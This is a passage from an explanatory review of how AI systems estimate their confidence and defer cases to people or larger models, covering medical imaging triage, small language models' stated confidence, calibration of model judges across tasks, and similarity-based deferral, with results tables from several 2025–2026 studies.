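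In a randomised Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings in the software group, compared with 1.76 in the control group. ecancer lists the use of one type of mammography machine and one AI system among the trial's limitations.

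Chest X-ray systems also sort cases in routine care. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a Singapore clinic where, since January 2025, family doctors have been able to act on X-rays tagged as normal before a radiologist reports on them. Radiologists still report on every image. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that the share of X-rays such systems handled alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% between studies. This was largely because some samples contained many more sick patients than others, so the share measured in one population is a poor guide to the share in another.

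These results show that sorting by an AI score can work in practice. But detection and recall rates combine the software's errors with the radiologists' decisions and are averaged over a whole programme, so we can't tell from them whether a threshold's error rate stayed the same when the scanner or the population changed.

### Confidence in a free-form answer

A language model has K = 4 classes when it chooses among four options, but no fixed list of classes when it writes its own answer. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, and many of them mean the same thing. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia would write "Canberra" with probability 0.4, "It's Canberra" with 0.3, "The capital is Canberra" with 0.2 and "Sydney" with 0.1. Its most likely wording has a probability of only 0.4, although it would name Canberra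 90% of the time.

Researchers therefore usually estimate the probability that the answer is right, so the problem again has only two outcomes, right or wrong. They can compute this probability from the token probabilities, ask the model to state it as a number, ask another model to judge the answer, or sample several answers and measure how many agree in meaning. In the example, about nine in ten samples would agree on Canberra.

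*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that token-level entropy was not a useful signal in models below about 8 billion parameters, but agreement between samples was good enough to decide which questions to pass to a larger model. Deferring this way used more tokens than the small model alone in all 35 combinations of model and dataset. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) notes that written confidence is often better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. But for one model tested on languages with little training data, written confidence was worse than token probabilities for deciding when to defer.

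The benefit also depends on what receives the deferred question. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?*, passing questions to a strong model from another family gave an average gain of 26.0%, compared with 3.0% for a weaker model from the same family. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) warns that low confidence may not identify the errors a larger model can correct.

### Small models that state their confidence

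*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) provides the clearest test of an old threshold on new data. Eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions with two to five options and wrote a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. For each model and task, Shen used 200 labelled questions to fit the calibrator and choose a threshold.

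The models' median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on every task, whether they were right 22% or 92% of the time. Temperature scaling could not correct the worst cases because Shen applied it to the single confidence value the model wrote, treated as the probability of being right. Even an infinite temperature lowers that value only to 0.5. A model that is right 22.4% of the time then has an ECE of at least 0.276, and Qwen2.5-0.5B had 0.283. Platt scaling, which can also shift confidence up or down by a constant, reduced its ECE to 0.060. If the models had supplied a logit for each of four options, temperature scaling could have lowered confidence to 0.25.

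Even after calibration, confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is random. Shen then used a method like Gogulapati's to look for thresholds that would keep the error rate among answered questions below 20% with 95% confidence, and found them for only three of the 22 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Answer rate | Error rate among answered |
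|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No combination passed at the 10% limit. These failures are partly due to the small calibration sets. Gemma3-12B got 10.8% of the ARC test questions wrong without deferring, but still failed at the 20% limit. To pass at the 10% limit with 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answered all 200 calibration questions could make at most eight errors, or 4%.

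Shen also took thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% error rate and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the limit.

| Model | Answer rate on TruthfulQA | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% |

Four of the models answered nearly everything because their confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell. Fitting a separate temperature for each task, which required 200 TruthfulQA labels, reduced Gemma3-12B's error rate to 20.9% at an answer rate of 34.8%. Its main problem was the level of its confidence, which recalibration helped correct. Llama3.1-8B's error rate remained at 49.9% because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

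A confidence threshold can also affect languages unequally. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* cites a 2026 finding by Yao and colleagues that English requests pass a single shared threshold more often than requests in other languages. English still had a higher answer rate when each language had its own threshold, set for the same error rate.

### Recalibrating model judges for a new task

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and they can use the judge's confidence to decide which answers to send to a person. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether calibrating a judge on one kind of task helps on another. Thirteen judges gave the probability that a stored answer was correct, a two-outcome task, in eight areas that included mathematics, coding and summarisation, with only 40 items per area. The table covers eight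 small judges and 448 moves from one area to another. "Made worse" is the share of moves in which calibration gave a higher Brier score than no calibration.

| Calibrator | Labels used for fitting | Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.414 | |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the source | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All areas except the target | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target | 0.243 | 9% |
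| Platt scaling | 24 from the source | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the target | 0.278 | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab compare the 9% for temperature scaling on target labels with the 34% for Platt scaling on source labels, which changes both the calibrator and the labels. Target labels made a large difference to Platt scaling but only a small one to temperature scaling, where the gap between 13% and 9% is well within the uncertainty.

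As a baseline, a judge that always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25. The uncalibrated judges did much worse than that, and the best calibrator did only slightly better. Temperature scaling may have done well here mostly because a high temperature pulls every probability towards 0.5.

Repairs without target labels failed for the reasons the theory suggests. Importance weighting gave the same result as ordinary Platt scaling, because the texts from two areas had so little in common that no source items resembled the target. A correction for label shift worsened the average Brier score. The difference in accuracy between two areas did not reliably predict whether calibration would carry over, and a statistical test based on that difference detected only 13% of the failures even with 1,024 target labels.

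Platt scaling, fitted on the other areas, improved the probabilities but made deferral worse. The rule, fixed in advance, was to accept a judgement if its confidence was at least 0.5. Calibration moved many judgements below that threshold, which was not adjusted to match, so the answer rate fell from 74% to 37% and the expected loss from the decisions rose.

### Deferring by closeness to the training data

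Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds closeness to the training data into the probabilities themselves. The method adds a small network, an adaptor, to a frozen language model and compares each new text with the training texts. It then replaces the softmax with

p_k = (2 + q)^(d·z_k) / [ (2 + q)^(d·z₁) + … + (2 + q)^(d·z_K) ]

Here q is the number of training texts in a row, starting from the nearest, that have the predicted class and were classified correctly. The number d is 1 for a text very close to the training data and 0 for one further away than any text in the calibration set. For two classes with logits 1 and 0, confidence is 0.99 when q = 98 and d = 1. If q stays at 98, confidence falls to 0.76 when d = 0.25 and to 0.50 when d = 0. When q = 0 and d = 1, confidence is 0.67.

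The system answers only if both the confidence and a combined measure of similarity exceed limits fitted on source calibration data. Schmaltz, of the company Reexpress AI, aimed for 95% accuracy on two yes-or-no tasks and used no target labels. In one, classifiers trained to detect sentiment in film reviews were tested on social media posts. In the other, classifiers trained to check facts in sentences made from templates were tested on sentences written by a language model. Each cell gives the approximate answer rate, then the accuracy on answered cases.

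| Test data | Language model | Temperature scaling | Adaptor with temperature scaling | Schmaltz's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Phi-3.5 | 90% / 95% | 83% / 99% | 68% / 99% |
| Film reviews | Mixtral | 98% / 94% | 84% / 99% | 74% / 99% |
| Social media posts | Phi-3.5 | 79% / 84% | 7% / 87% | under 2% / 100% |
| Social media posts | Mixtral | 90% / 71% | 6% / 91% | 2% / 95% |
| Written statements | Phi-3.5 | 75% / 88% | 36% / 88% | 12% / 100% |
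| Written statements | Mixtral | 93% / 75% | 38% / 91% | 0% |

In this rare case, limits set before a shift still met their accuracy target afterwards, because the system deferred almost everything. This is safe but saves little work. The system answered at most about one in fifty social media posts. It answered 12% of written statements, which is about 29 sentences, and labelled them all true.

The results also don't show that the method ranks errors better than confidence does, because the methods weren't compared at the same answer rate. The most confident 2% of temperature-scaled predictions might also have been very accurate. A Bayesian final layer for Mixtral reached 96% accuracy on the posts while answering about 12% of them, although only 79% of its negative predictions were right.

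### What is missing for the strongest models

Recent routing systems pair small models with fairly strong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lets a local model keep its answer or pass the question to Qwen3.7-Flash. The deferral threshold limits how often the local model keeps a wrong answer when Qwen3.7-Flash would have been right. With that limit at 2%, extra training on confidence cut one model's deferral rate from 82.9% to 33.3%. The resulting systems were right about as often as Qwen3.7-Flash alone (82.6%). The limit covers only errors that deferral would have avoided, so a system can meet it and still get 17% of its answers wrong.

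None of these studies tests how calibration or deferral holds up under shift in the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from the one frontier judge in Afrin and Shihab's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have overtaken. Its uncalibrated Brier score of 0.232 was the best of any judge. Platt scaling fitted on another area worsened the score to 0.284, while fitting on 16 labels from the target area improved it to 0.180. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, and Platt scaling fitted on the source area made them worse in 55% of moves between areas. A calibrator fitted on the wrong task may therefore harm a strong judge more than a weak one, because the weak judge has more error to remove. Afrin and Shihab also cite *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores the stated probabilities of frontier models but does not test whether a calibrator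 fitted on one task works on another.
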